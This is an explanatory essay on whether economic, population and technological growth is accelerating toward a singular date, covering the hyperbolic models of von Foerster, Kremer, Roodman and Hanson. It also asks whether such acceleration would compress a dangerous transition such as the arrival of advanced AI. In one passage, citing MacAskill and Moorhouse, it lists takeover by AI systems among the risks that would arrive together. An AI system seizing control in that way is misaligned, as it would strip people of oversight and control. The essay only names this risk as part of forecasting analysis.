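# Are technological and social trends accelerating, and would acceleration shorten a catastrophic transition?

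## What acceleration is and how it could shorten a transition

Accelerating change is the idea that the pace of technological, economic and social development is increasing. Economists, historians of technology and researchers who study global catastrophes have all worked with some version of it. Catastrophe researchers usually pair the claim that growth in computing, communication and economic output is speeding up with a second claim, that this speed-up would squeeze a dangerous transition, or several at once, into a few years. A transition here is a change from one state of the world to a very different one, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons or of machines that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

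The two steps can fail separately. Output could accelerate while the dangerous part of a transition depends on something slow, such as building factories or passing laws, in which case the transition would still take decades. A transition could also be over within a few years without any acceleration, if growth was already fast and stayed fast. Even if both steps hold, it remains to be worked out whether a short dangerous period is worse than a long one.

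### One equation for three kinds of growth

Take any quantity y that grows, for instance gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. Its growth rate, g, is the percentage by which it grows in a year, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, ties the growth rate to the level already reached:

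g = s × y^B

Here s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B, the feedback exponent, sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of y. If B is 0, y^B is always 1, so the growth rate stays at s and growth is exponential, with each doubling taking the same time. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as y rises. This is hyperbolic growth, a type of superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Acceleration, in the strict sense, means a rising growth rate, so an economy that grows by 9% every year is growing fast but not accelerating.

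The equation comes from a 1960 article by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, and Roodman repeats their explanation of what B represents. If two separate populations each grow at 2% a year, their total also grows at 2%, so exponential growth requires no interaction between the parts of a system. B can be above 0 only if the parts interact, for example when people copy one another's inventions, so that a larger population improves its methods sooner. Competition for limited land or food lowers B.

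If B is above 0, doubling y multiplies y^B, and therefore the growth rate, by 2^B. The whole of the next doubling runs that much faster, so each doubling takes 2^−B times as long as the one before: half as long if B is 1, about 68% as long if B is 0.55. Because the doubling times shrink by a fixed proportion, infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. In Roodman's solution of the equation, that total, counted from a starting level y₀, is y₀^−B/(sB). The growth rate at the start, g, is s × y₀^B, so the time left is 1/(B × g). The curve reaches infinity at that date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The sensible reading is that the model must fail at or before then, since no real quantity becomes infinite.

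A table in *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) illustrates this. It starts with a population of two growing at 2% a year, and the growth rate doubles each time the population doubles. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second 17.33, the third 8.66, and each later one half as long as the one before. The population passes 1,000 by year 69.16, and infinitely many doublings are complete by year 69.3. (The table holds the growth rate fixed within each doubling. In the smooth equation, with B = 1 and the same initial 2%, the rate rises continuously and the singularity comes after 50 years.) Sornette and Cauwels, who study market bubbles, treat the singular date as a sign that the process must change character by then, through a crash or a correction.

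Acceleration does not always lead to such a date. Roodman describes an older model of population and technology whose solutions are double exponentials, curves in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but in the long run the doubling times shrink only like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, a series whose sum grows without limit. Growth therefore keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite in finite time. Shrinking doubling times are thus evidence of acceleration, but much weaker evidence of a singularity.

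### Speed without acceleration

Suppose the dangerous part of a transition lasts as long as it takes some technology's capability to rise 32-fold (five doublings). The table compares three paths: steady growth of 3% a year, growth that starts at 3% a year and accelerates with B = 0.55 (Roodman's estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE), and steady growth of 9% a year. All rates compound continuously.

| Doubling | Steady 3% | From 3%, with B = 0.55 | Steady 9% |
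|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23.1 years | 19.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 2nd | 23.1 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| 3rd | 23.1 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 4th | 23.1 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| 5th | 23.1 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 32-fold rise | about 116 years | about 52 years | about 39 years |

Acceleration cuts the time from about 116 years to about 52, but steady growth at 9% takes only about 39. Fast growth can therefore shorten a transition without accelerating, so evidence against acceleration is not by itself evidence that a transition will be slow.

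Acceleration changes how the years are divided among the doublings. On the accelerating path, growth reaches 9% only around year 40, after the steady 9% path has finished. The accelerating path's fifth doubling then takes about 4 years, compared with nearly 8 at a steady 9%. If most of the danger lies in the last doubling, the accelerating path has the shorter dangerous period even though the whole rise takes longer. It also gives less warning. Sornette and Cauwels point out that a hyperbolic curve can rise more slowly than an exponential one for most of its course and overtake it only near the end.

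### Three meanings of a shorter window

The transition window is the span of years in which most of a transition's change, or most of its risk, occurs. A "shorter window" can mean that the transition comes earlier, that it takes less time once it begins, or that several dangerous developments happen in the same years.

An earlier transition leaves less time to prepare. If a technology has to improve 32-fold before it becomes dangerous, steady growth of 9% a year brings the danger about 77 years sooner than steady growth of 3% a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* separates the question of when the danger begins from how long it lasts. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, he asks how long it would take, if and when someone builds a machine of human-level intelligence, to get from there to a radically superintelligent one. He calls this a slow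 takeoff if it lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one if it lasts months or years, and a fast one if it lasts minutes to days. These categories don't depend on the start date, so a fast takeoff could begin in a hundred years and a slow one tomorrow.

Whether a shorter transition is harder to handle depends on what else speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. They add that if every historical process accelerated equally, only the dates would change, because decision-makers would be ten times faster too. Problems arise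 when some processes, such as human thought, negotiation and the fixed schedules of institutions, do not keep pace. They compare this to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They also expect fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, to speed up more than those that depend on slow or costly experiments, such as drug development. A fast field could therefore produce a danger while the defence against it is still in trials in a slow one. The people running those trials may have very little time to finish them, even if the number of years available seems manageable.

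The third meaning is convergence. A convergence window is a transition window that several dangerous developments share. MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons of mass destruction, takeover by AI systems, AI-enabled autocracy and the moral standing of digital minds among the challenges that would arrive in rapid succession. The idea does not depend on AI. LePoire's *Preparing for the 21st Century Existential Risks* describes transitions in energy, environment, population and economies converging during a period of accelerating change, with social responses lagging behind.

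The growth paths in the table illustrate how this can happen. Suppose that one dangerous technology appears when capability has risen 8-fold and another when it has risen 32-fold, and that society needs twenty years to bring either under control. At a steady 3%, they appear 46 years apart, so the first has long been under control when the second appears. At a steady 9%, the gap is about 15 years, so both are uncontrolled for about five years. On the accelerating path, the gap is about 10 years and the overlap about 10. These overlaps depend on the assumption that control always takes twenty years. If control sped up in step with the technology, the dangers would appear closer together but never overlap.

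Estimating the risk in such a window requires the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet. *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, a working draft by Shovelain and Turchin (2018), gives examples of how the total chance builds up over time when the hazard rate is constant. At 10% a year, the total chance reaches 95% in 28 years. If a hundred groups hold a dangerous technology and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year, and the total chance reaches 10% in a century and 95% only after some 3,000 years. When two independent dangers overlap, their hazard rates roughly add if both are small.

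Concentrating a risk into fewer years raises the hazard rate without necessarily raising the total risk. A 40% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over fifty years means a hazard rate of about 1% a year, while the same 40% spread over ten years means about 5% a year. Shovelain and Turchin expect catastrophic risk to condense into a single "dangerous decade", but their main case for this assumes a technology that doubles every two years, with no shortening of the doubling time. Their conclusion therefore depends on the speed of progress and doesn't require acceleration.

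### A single step up, or a rate that keeps rising

Suppose growth has risen from 3% to 9% a year, so the doubling time has fallen from 23 years to under 8. If the change was a single step, the doubling time stays there, growth is exponential again at a higher rate, and there is no singularity ahead. If instead the rate is following the hyperbolic equation with B = 0.55, the next doubling takes 6.4 years, the one after that takes 4.4, and the singularity is about 20 years away. Average growth is higher after the change in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether the rate kept rising afterwards.

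A short series makes it hard to tell whether growth is still accelerating or has stepped up once, as a forecast of AI progress shows. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The time horizon doubled about every 7 months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole and about every 3.5 months from 2024 onward. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the faster doubling among their reasons to take superexponential growth seriously, but warned that it rested on few data points. Before accounting for any effect of AI on AI research, Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. However, a single step up in the growth rate would also produce the drop from 7 months to 3.5.

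In their superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, their median estimate, infinitely many doublings would fit into 45 months, compared with ten at a steady pace. The difference would be hard to detect early on, because the first five doublings take about 18 months on the accelerating path and 22.5 on the steady one, a gap that noisy measurements could hide.

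A series of steps, each to a higher growth rate than the last, is also acceleration over the long run, even though the rate doesn't rise in most years. How to interpret the long-run record depends largely on whether growth rose in such steps, and there are four main views. The first is that the record follows a single hyperbolic curve, with some noise, and that growth is heading for a date at which the curve becomes infinite. The second, which Roodman traces to a 2000 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, is that growth jumps between growth modes, long periods of roughly constant growth such as the farming and industrial eras. The third is that the long acceleration has ended. Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, and Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*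 argues that output needs an exponentially growing population just to keep growing at a steady rate. The fourth is that AI will restart the acceleration by supplying the minds that population growth no longer does. This could perhaps raise GWP growth to 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate, which Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* cites as the mark of transformative AI.

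## The view that growth is heading for a singular date

Over most of the past twelve thousand years, the human population and its output grew faster the larger they became. A hyperbolic curve describes that record with only a few constants, and economists explain its shape by arguing that more people come up with more ideas, and better ideas keep more people alive. The fitted curves reach a singularity within this century if they are extended forward.

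### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted the best-known curve of this kind to world population. In standard population models, growth slowed as numbers rose, as it does among fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his coauthors thought that people might do better in larger numbers because they can communicate and form coalitions. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population and estimated the strength of this effect from the data.

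The data were 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after they had thrown out figures that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where N is the population and t is the date in years. The estimates deviate from this curve by about 7% on average (root mean square). The exponent of 0.990 corresponds to a feedback exponent B of 1/0.990, or about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. At any date, the next doubling takes about half of the time left before the singularity.

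The predicted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, with a statistical margin of 5.5 years either way. Von Foerster chose Friday, 13 November partly because it was his birthday, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). He and his co-authors also calculated how close earlier observers could have come to the date by applying the same equation to the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

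As TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported, von Foerster did not believe that the population would become infinite. His argument was about what could stop the growth. Technology had kept food supply in step with population for about a hundred generations, and the small deviations from the curve suggested that it would continue to do so, so he did not expect famine to stop the growth, as pessimists did. The remaining option was deliberate control. His 1960 article proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for holding the population at a constant level, which would have required roughly halving the birth rate.

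The date has passed, and researchers marked it in Vienna at the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*. The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the actual population, both in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6 |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 |
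| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The actual figures up to 1990 were compiled by Kremer in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the last is the UN's estimate for 2024, as given in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula gave more than three times the actual population in 2020 and nearly twelve times in 2025. For its first thirty years, though, its figures were too low. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall finds that hyperbolic growth beat the conventional demographic projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which kept underestimating the population. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the actual population fell behind the formula only from about 1993.

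The growth rate had started falling much earlier, along with birth rates, after peaking at 2.1% in 1968. Under the formula it should have kept rising, because it equals 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the singular date. That gives 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% around 1980 and 14% in 2020. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The acceleration had ended some 25 years before the population dropped below the curve, so anyone who compared only the totals would still have judged the forecast a success during that time.

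Birchenall argues that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The constants that fit the last two thousand years evidently don't fit the several thousand before them. The 1960 formula also fails if someone runs it backwards far enough, because it puts the first human being some 200 billion years ago. Von Foerster and his co-authors pointed out themselves that this is before the universe began.

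### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster and colleagues offered an informal explanation based on coalitions but no economic model. Kremer derived nearly the same equation from two assumptions about how technology and population affect each other.

His first assumption concerns ideas. One farmer's use of a better ploughing method doesn't stop anyone else from using it, a property economists call non-rivalry. Suppose each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and all of them can use every one. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the population p:

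growth rate of technology = r × p

where r is research productivity per person.

The second assumption comes from Malthus. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Kremer writes total output as A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is below 1. Income per person is then A × p^(α−1). If income is above subsistence, the population grows, and the extra people push income per person back down. Better technology therefore supports more people at the old standard of living. How many more depends on 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land. If that share is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people.

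Putting the two together gives

growth rate of population = r × p / (1 − α)

The growth rate rises in proportion to the population, so B is 1.

Inventions might get harder to make as technology advances. Kremer considers an extreme version of this, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to the level of technology, so its percentage effect keeps shrinking. The population's growth rate is then proportional to p^α, or roughly p^(2/3). The acceleration is weaker, but B is still well above 0. However, the argument does require the Malthusian link from technology back to population. That link breaks once richer people choose to have fewer children, and Kremer's fuller model includes this decline in fertility.

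The mechanism applies to the world as a whole, or to any region with no outside contact. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it was rich because it could use inventions from the rest of the world. Comparing modern countries by population is therefore a weak test of the mechanism.

Kremer ran two tests that avoid this problem. In the first, he used estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990 to regress the growth rate in each of 37 periods on the population at the start of the period. Each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of additional annual growth (standard error 0.03). The coefficient would have been zero if technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population. The intercept was close to zero, as the theory requires, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

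The last few data points strongly influence that figure. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the coefficient barely changed, at 0.50, but the share of variation explained fell to 62%. He also estimated the exponent instead of assuming it was 1, and got values from 0.91 to 1.43 depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960. He warned against relying too heavily on these estimates, since quite different exponents fit the data almost equally well.

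Population growth also accelerated before the industrial era. In Kremer's figures, it averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. The early rates rest on archaeological guesswork, but the first two differ so much that even serious errors would not reverse their order. The increase from 0.037% to 0.073% is less certain. For the 1980s, his regression line gives growth of about 2.3% a year, but the actual rate was 1.8%.

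His other test used regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and so should have advanced faster. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, with its hunter-gatherers, and then Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. If the order were random, the chance that it would match the order of land area would be 1 in 24. Including tiny Flinders Island, where the population died out, reduces the chance to 1 in 120.

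Kremer also set the model's one free constant to match the Old World, then calculated how densely populated each region should have been in 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated people per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

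The model fits Australia and Tasmania well but puts the density of the Americas about six times too low. It also requires a constant about six times the one from the regression on world population. Kremer suggests several possible reasons, including bad estimates for 10,000 BCE and slow diffusion within the Old World. Four regions are a very small sample, and the larger ones had other advantages, such as more species of plants and animals to domesticate. The comparison is still the best evidence that population influenced technology, because a curve fitted to the whole world can't separate population from technology.

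### A later date and an early bend

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, repeated von Foerster's exercise with UN population figures up to 1998. Their plain hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in 2078, half a century later than the 1960 fit. It rises as the time left before that date to the power −1.9, which corresponds to a B of about 0.53, roughly half of von Foerster's value. One would expect this change if the growth rate had stopped rising in the meantime.

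Johansen and Sornette then added waves to the curve. In physics, some processes that approach a singularity speed up in bursts, and the time between bursts shrinks by a constant ratio as the singularity nears. A curve with such waves fitted the population data with about a quarter of the error and put the date at 2056, although a second solution gave 2079. To test how stable the date was, they refitted the curve to eight versions of the data, leaving out early or late points or adding the estimate for 1999. Seven versions gave similar results, which they summarised as 2052 ± 10; the exception was the series that stopped in 1970. The ten-year margin therefore describes how far the date moves when a few points are added or removed. It leaves out the uncertainty about whether the curve should have waves, which shifts the date by more than twenty years on the same data.

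They also found faster-than-exponential growth in GWP since the year 0 and in several stock market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790, for which they estimated a singular date of 2053. The agreement between population, output and share prices is less impressive than it would be if the series were independent, because the early GWP figures were partly derived from population data. The figures came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who filled a long gap in the record by using the relation between population growth and income per person (Hanson 2000).

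The Dow fit produced a testable forecast. Johansen and Sornette calculated that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised readers to take the extrapolation with a "hand-full of salt". The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and was still below 50,000 at the end of 2025, so it would have to more than double within a year to reach 100,000 in 2026.

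Johansen and Sornette extended Kremer's argument to an economy with a fixed population. In their model, the yearly addition to technology depends on existing technology to the power θ and on capital to the power β. If θ is below 1, technology can't produce a singularity on its own, because equal percentage gains become harder as technology advances. But better technology also raises output, and some of that output becomes capital that supports more research. Johansen and Sornette show that the combined system reaches a singularity in finite time whenever θ + β is greater than 1. So acceleration doesn't require population growth if capital contributes enough to research.

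Population growth had been slowing for thirty years when they published, but they argued that this was compatible with a singularity because real systems always depart from the ideal equations before the singular date. For example, a coin spinning on a table whirls faster and faster as it settles. In the ideal equations it makes infinitely many turns in a finite time, but friction stops it first. They dated the peak in population growth to 1970, about 80 years before their singular date. They called the transition abrupt because 80 years is only about 4% of the two-thousand-year record.

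However, a curve that starts to round off 80 years before the singular date bends too early to fit a transition into a few years. With their exponent for the wavy curve, about 1.35, and ignoring the waves, a population 80 years from the date has a doubling time of roughly 32 years. The rounding-off removes the later doublings, which would have taken ten years or even two. Growth on such a curve accelerates for millennia without ever producing a very short transition window. The claim is also hard to test, because both a rising growth rate and a falling one now count as signs that the singular date is near. The theory would be in clear trouble only if 2052 passed with growth much as it is today.

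### Counting milestones

Other writers have looked for the same pattern in lists of major events. Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), built on work by the physicist Theodore Modis and used lists of turning points from the formation of the galaxy to the recent past. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a series from the origin of life to the information revolution. In each case the gaps between events shrink towards the present. Johansen and Sornette describe a series by Nottale, Chaline and Grou of 14 economic crises in Western civilisation from 6500 BCE to 1975, which converges on 2080 ± 30.

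The usual objection is that people remember recent events better. Suppose major events happened at a steady rate, but the chance of one being listed was inversely proportional to its age. A compiler would then list about as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, although the second period is ten times as long. The gaps between listed events would shrink by a constant ratio and converge on the compiler's own time. Johansen and Sornette cite the historical periods in the work of the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza as further support, but those periods show the same pattern. They are about equally spaced on a logarithmic scale of time before the present. Half of the 14 economic crises date from 1400 or later, which could mean that crises became more frequent or that historians know more about modern Europe than about ancient Egypt.

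Kurzweil replied by combining fifteen lists from different sources, which showed much the same trend. This and Panov's independent series make it unlikely that one person's taste produced the pattern. Neither helps against a bias shared by all the compilers, who lived in the same few decades. A better reply is that fading memory should make a list converge on the date when someone compiled it, whereas the fitted dates are later. The difference is about 80 years for the economic crises, well outside the stated margin, but only about 25 years for the longer lists.

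Population estimates show that population growth sped up over the long run, and they don't depend on which inventions people find memorable. Lists of milestones show the same pattern and extend it to periods before humans existed, but the choice of events is most arbitrary for those periods.

Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-analysed both long series. He measured the pace of change by the number of milestones per unit of time and found that it rises almost exactly in inverse proportion to the time left before a singular date. That date was 2029 for the list Kurzweil used and 2027 for Panov's, and Korotayev noted that both results are close to von Foerster's equation.

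Korotayev reads the singular date as an inflection point, after which the pace of change begins a long slowdown, whereas Kurzweil expected technological change to become enormously faster near it. Population is a precedent for Korotayev's reading, since it followed the same type of curve with nearly the same singular date and stopped accelerating about sixty years before that date. If the other series do the same, change would be faster around the singular date than at any time before or after.

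### World output with random shocks

The argument could still hold despite slower population growth if what matters is how much a society can spend on finding new ideas. Roodman therefore fitted his model to gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. GWP growth has slowed less than population growth. His series starts at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) and ends at about $74 trillion. Most people lived close to subsistence until 1800, so the series before then is little more than population multiplied by a constant, and it adds to the population data mainly for the last two centuries.

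Kremer and von Foerster fitted smooth curves, but Roodman wanted a model that could include the Black Death. In his model, growth at each moment depends partly on the current level of gross world product (GWP), as in the hyperbolic equation, and partly on a random shock, which can be good or bad. A shock has lasting effects because it changes the level from which all later growth proceeds. A society that has good shocks therefore gets rich early, and its growth rate rises early too.

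He chose the constants that made the actual history most likely, including a B of about 0.55, and then simulated thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point. Output explodes by 3000 BCE in one simulation and still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE in others. The actual record stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths.

In Roodman's fitted model, randomness gives output almost no chance of avoiding the singularity, though he had hoped it would. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the chance that a path never reaches infinity is 1 in 100 million, and the median date for reaching it is 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the chance of never reaching it is 1 in 10^69, and the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. These figures account for random shocks and uncertainty about the constants, but not for the possibility that the equation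 is wrong, which is the source of most of the doubt.

Roodman also found that the singularity doesn't require unusual economics. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects, which keeps growth steady. Roodman instead lets people invest in technology as they invest in factories. In his example, an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output a year. In the first generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so every input triples and output is multiplied by 9, to 36. Continuing in the same way, the generation after that would multiply output by 49.

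When Roodman's simulation includes natural resources that the economy uses up, output still takes off, but the boom exhausts the resources and output then collapses. He takes the prediction of infinity as a sign that the system is unstable and could go sharply up or down. Real innovations also take time to spread, so even on the upward path output would become very large instead of infinite.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and checking where the next figure fell among the simulated paths. If the model were right, the resulting percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been fitted to data from the earlier part of the industrial revolution. If the model were right and the results were independent, the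 chance of three in a row this high would be about 1 in 1,000. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, which counts against treating the whole record as one continuous acceleration. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has disputed that reading of the record on broader grounds.

The four results since 1990 were all low. The time left before the singularity is given by the formula 1/(B × g). If B is 0.55 and the singularity comes in 2047, GWP should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 and by nearly 9% in 2026. But it doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.6% a year. Putting that rate into the formula moves the singular date to around 2070, and the date will keep getting later as long as growth doesn't speed up.

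## The view that growth changes in jumps

If nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, the long-run record might consist of a few long periods of steady growth, with the rate changing between them. The ecologist Edward Deevey drew roughly this picture in 1960. He plotted human population on logarithmic scales and got one wave each for toolmaking, agriculture and industry, as Roodman recounts. Hanson (1998) turned the picture into a model of successive growth modes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, and used the spacing of past modes to forecast the next one.

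### Three exponentials joined together

Hanson revised the paper several times, and the figures here come from the May 2000 version. He used 54 estimates of world output, most of them De Long's, measured as the number of people it could support at subsistence. For the time before 10,000 BCE he substituted two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Population doubles about every 220,000 years between those two points, which is almost exactly the rate he then finds for the whole hunting era, so that growth mode rests on very little data.

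Adding the modes together would be the simplest way to combine them. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is x + y, and y takes over because it grows faster. Hanson prefers a more flexible formula, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, output is the plain sum of the two modes. If a is very large, output equals whichever mode is bigger, and the switch is instant. If a is close to 0, the switch takes extremely long. This is because total growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight, y^a / (x^a + y^a), climbs from near 0 to near 1 along an S-curve that is flatter when a is smaller. The weight takes about 4.4 / (a × the difference between the two growth rates) years to go from 10% to 90%.

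The table gives Hanson's fitted values, and its last column applies that formula to them.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output | a at its arrival | Weight goes from 10% to 90% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 | about 2,400 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | over 9.2 | 0.094 | about 430 years |

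Hanson reads a value of *a* above 1 as a sign that the new way of life displaced the old one, as farming did when it competed with hunting for land and labour. A value below 1 suggests that the two helped each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

The industrial transition is shorter in calendar years than the change to farming, but far more gradual relative to the pace of its time. It takes nearly half of a farming-era doubling, whereas the change to farming took about 1% of a hunting-era doubling. On this fit it isn't over, since industry becomes the larger influence only in 2020. The fitted growth rate is about 0.5% a year in 1700, 1.3% in 1820, 2.5% in 1900 and 5% in 2000. Growth accelerates continuously over those three centuries, just as it would on a hyperbola, so the two views are hardest to tell apart in the period with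 the best data.

Hanson's formula fits with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. A plain sum of four exponentials does almost as well, at 1.8%. The close fit is weaker evidence for jumps than it looks. Hanson's formula has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three, so it ought to fit better. He also compared it with a smooth hyperbola, not with one like Roodman's that allows for shocks. He reports that most of the remaining error comes from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the 54 points carry less information than 54 independent ones would.

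Hanson suggests that economies may have distinct growth modes because a faster way of growing may need a minimum size, density or level of technology before it can work. The activity that later drives faster growth can start much earlier. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double, so a fast-growing "scientific" sector may have been present long before it affected total output. Other economists have modeled economies that change phase. In *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Day and Walter model how population, technology and social infrastructure interact, and calculate the chance that one phase gives way to another or that the society collapses.

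### From past jumps to the next one

Hanson assumes in his forecast that the next change will resemble earlier ones. The doubling time shrank by a factor of about 246 between hunting and farming and about 144 between farming and industry. He adds a third case from before human economies existed. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and hunting-era growth was about 150 times faster. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor in turn gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks.

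The date is much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the next mode should arrive in 2072. Counting the doublings slightly differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Hanson then models such a transition, using the 2.3-week doubling time and assuming the change is as gradual as the one to industry. If the transition first became noticeable in 2041, the economy would by 2047 have grown by a larger factor than it had between two million BCE and 2040. He does not expect such growth to last long. Even a mode with a "slow" doubling time of two years would last only forty years if it ran for twenty doublings, and he thinks the economy would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

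The agreement among the three figures (1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks) is misleading. Hanson's own sum of four exponentials, which fits almost equally well, gives a range of 0.05 to 4 years. His published forecasts have also varied. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) forecasts a doubling time between one month and four years. Hanson (2000), the December revision of the main paper, gives a doubling time of days, which it says the evidence "weakly suggests". *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2006), a reprint of an essay already in circulation in 2004, gives 7 to 16 days, and the blog post *Testing My Growth Model* gives a month or less. The longest of these doubling times is about 200 times the shortest, although the historical record behind them hardly changed.

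Hanson also checked what his method would have predicted from data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials does very well, predicting a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, when the actual rise was 37-fold. His preferred formula predicts only a 22-fold rise, because it puts the arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. The estimated doubling time barely changes, from 6.3 years to 6.4. He concludes that the model predicts growth rates better than dates.

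The fitted growth rate does less well on the years since 2000, which are a harder test. On the fitted curve, growth should have risen from 5% in 2000 to about 5.5% in 2019, and output should have grown about 2.7-fold, but it only doubled. The sum of four exponentials is somewhat closer, at about 2.4-fold. The forecast starts from a 6.3-year doubling time, which no one has ever observed. Growth would settle at that pace once the industrial transition was complete, perhaps two centuries from now, but growth has not been moving towards it.

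A deeper weakness is that there are only two transitions between economic modes. The third transition compares brain size with output, which are different things. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls the extrapolation a reasonable best guess if the modes follow a regular pattern, but sees no very strong reason why they should. The two transitions also don't support a rule that each is sharper than the last, because the fitted a fell from 2.4 to 0.094.

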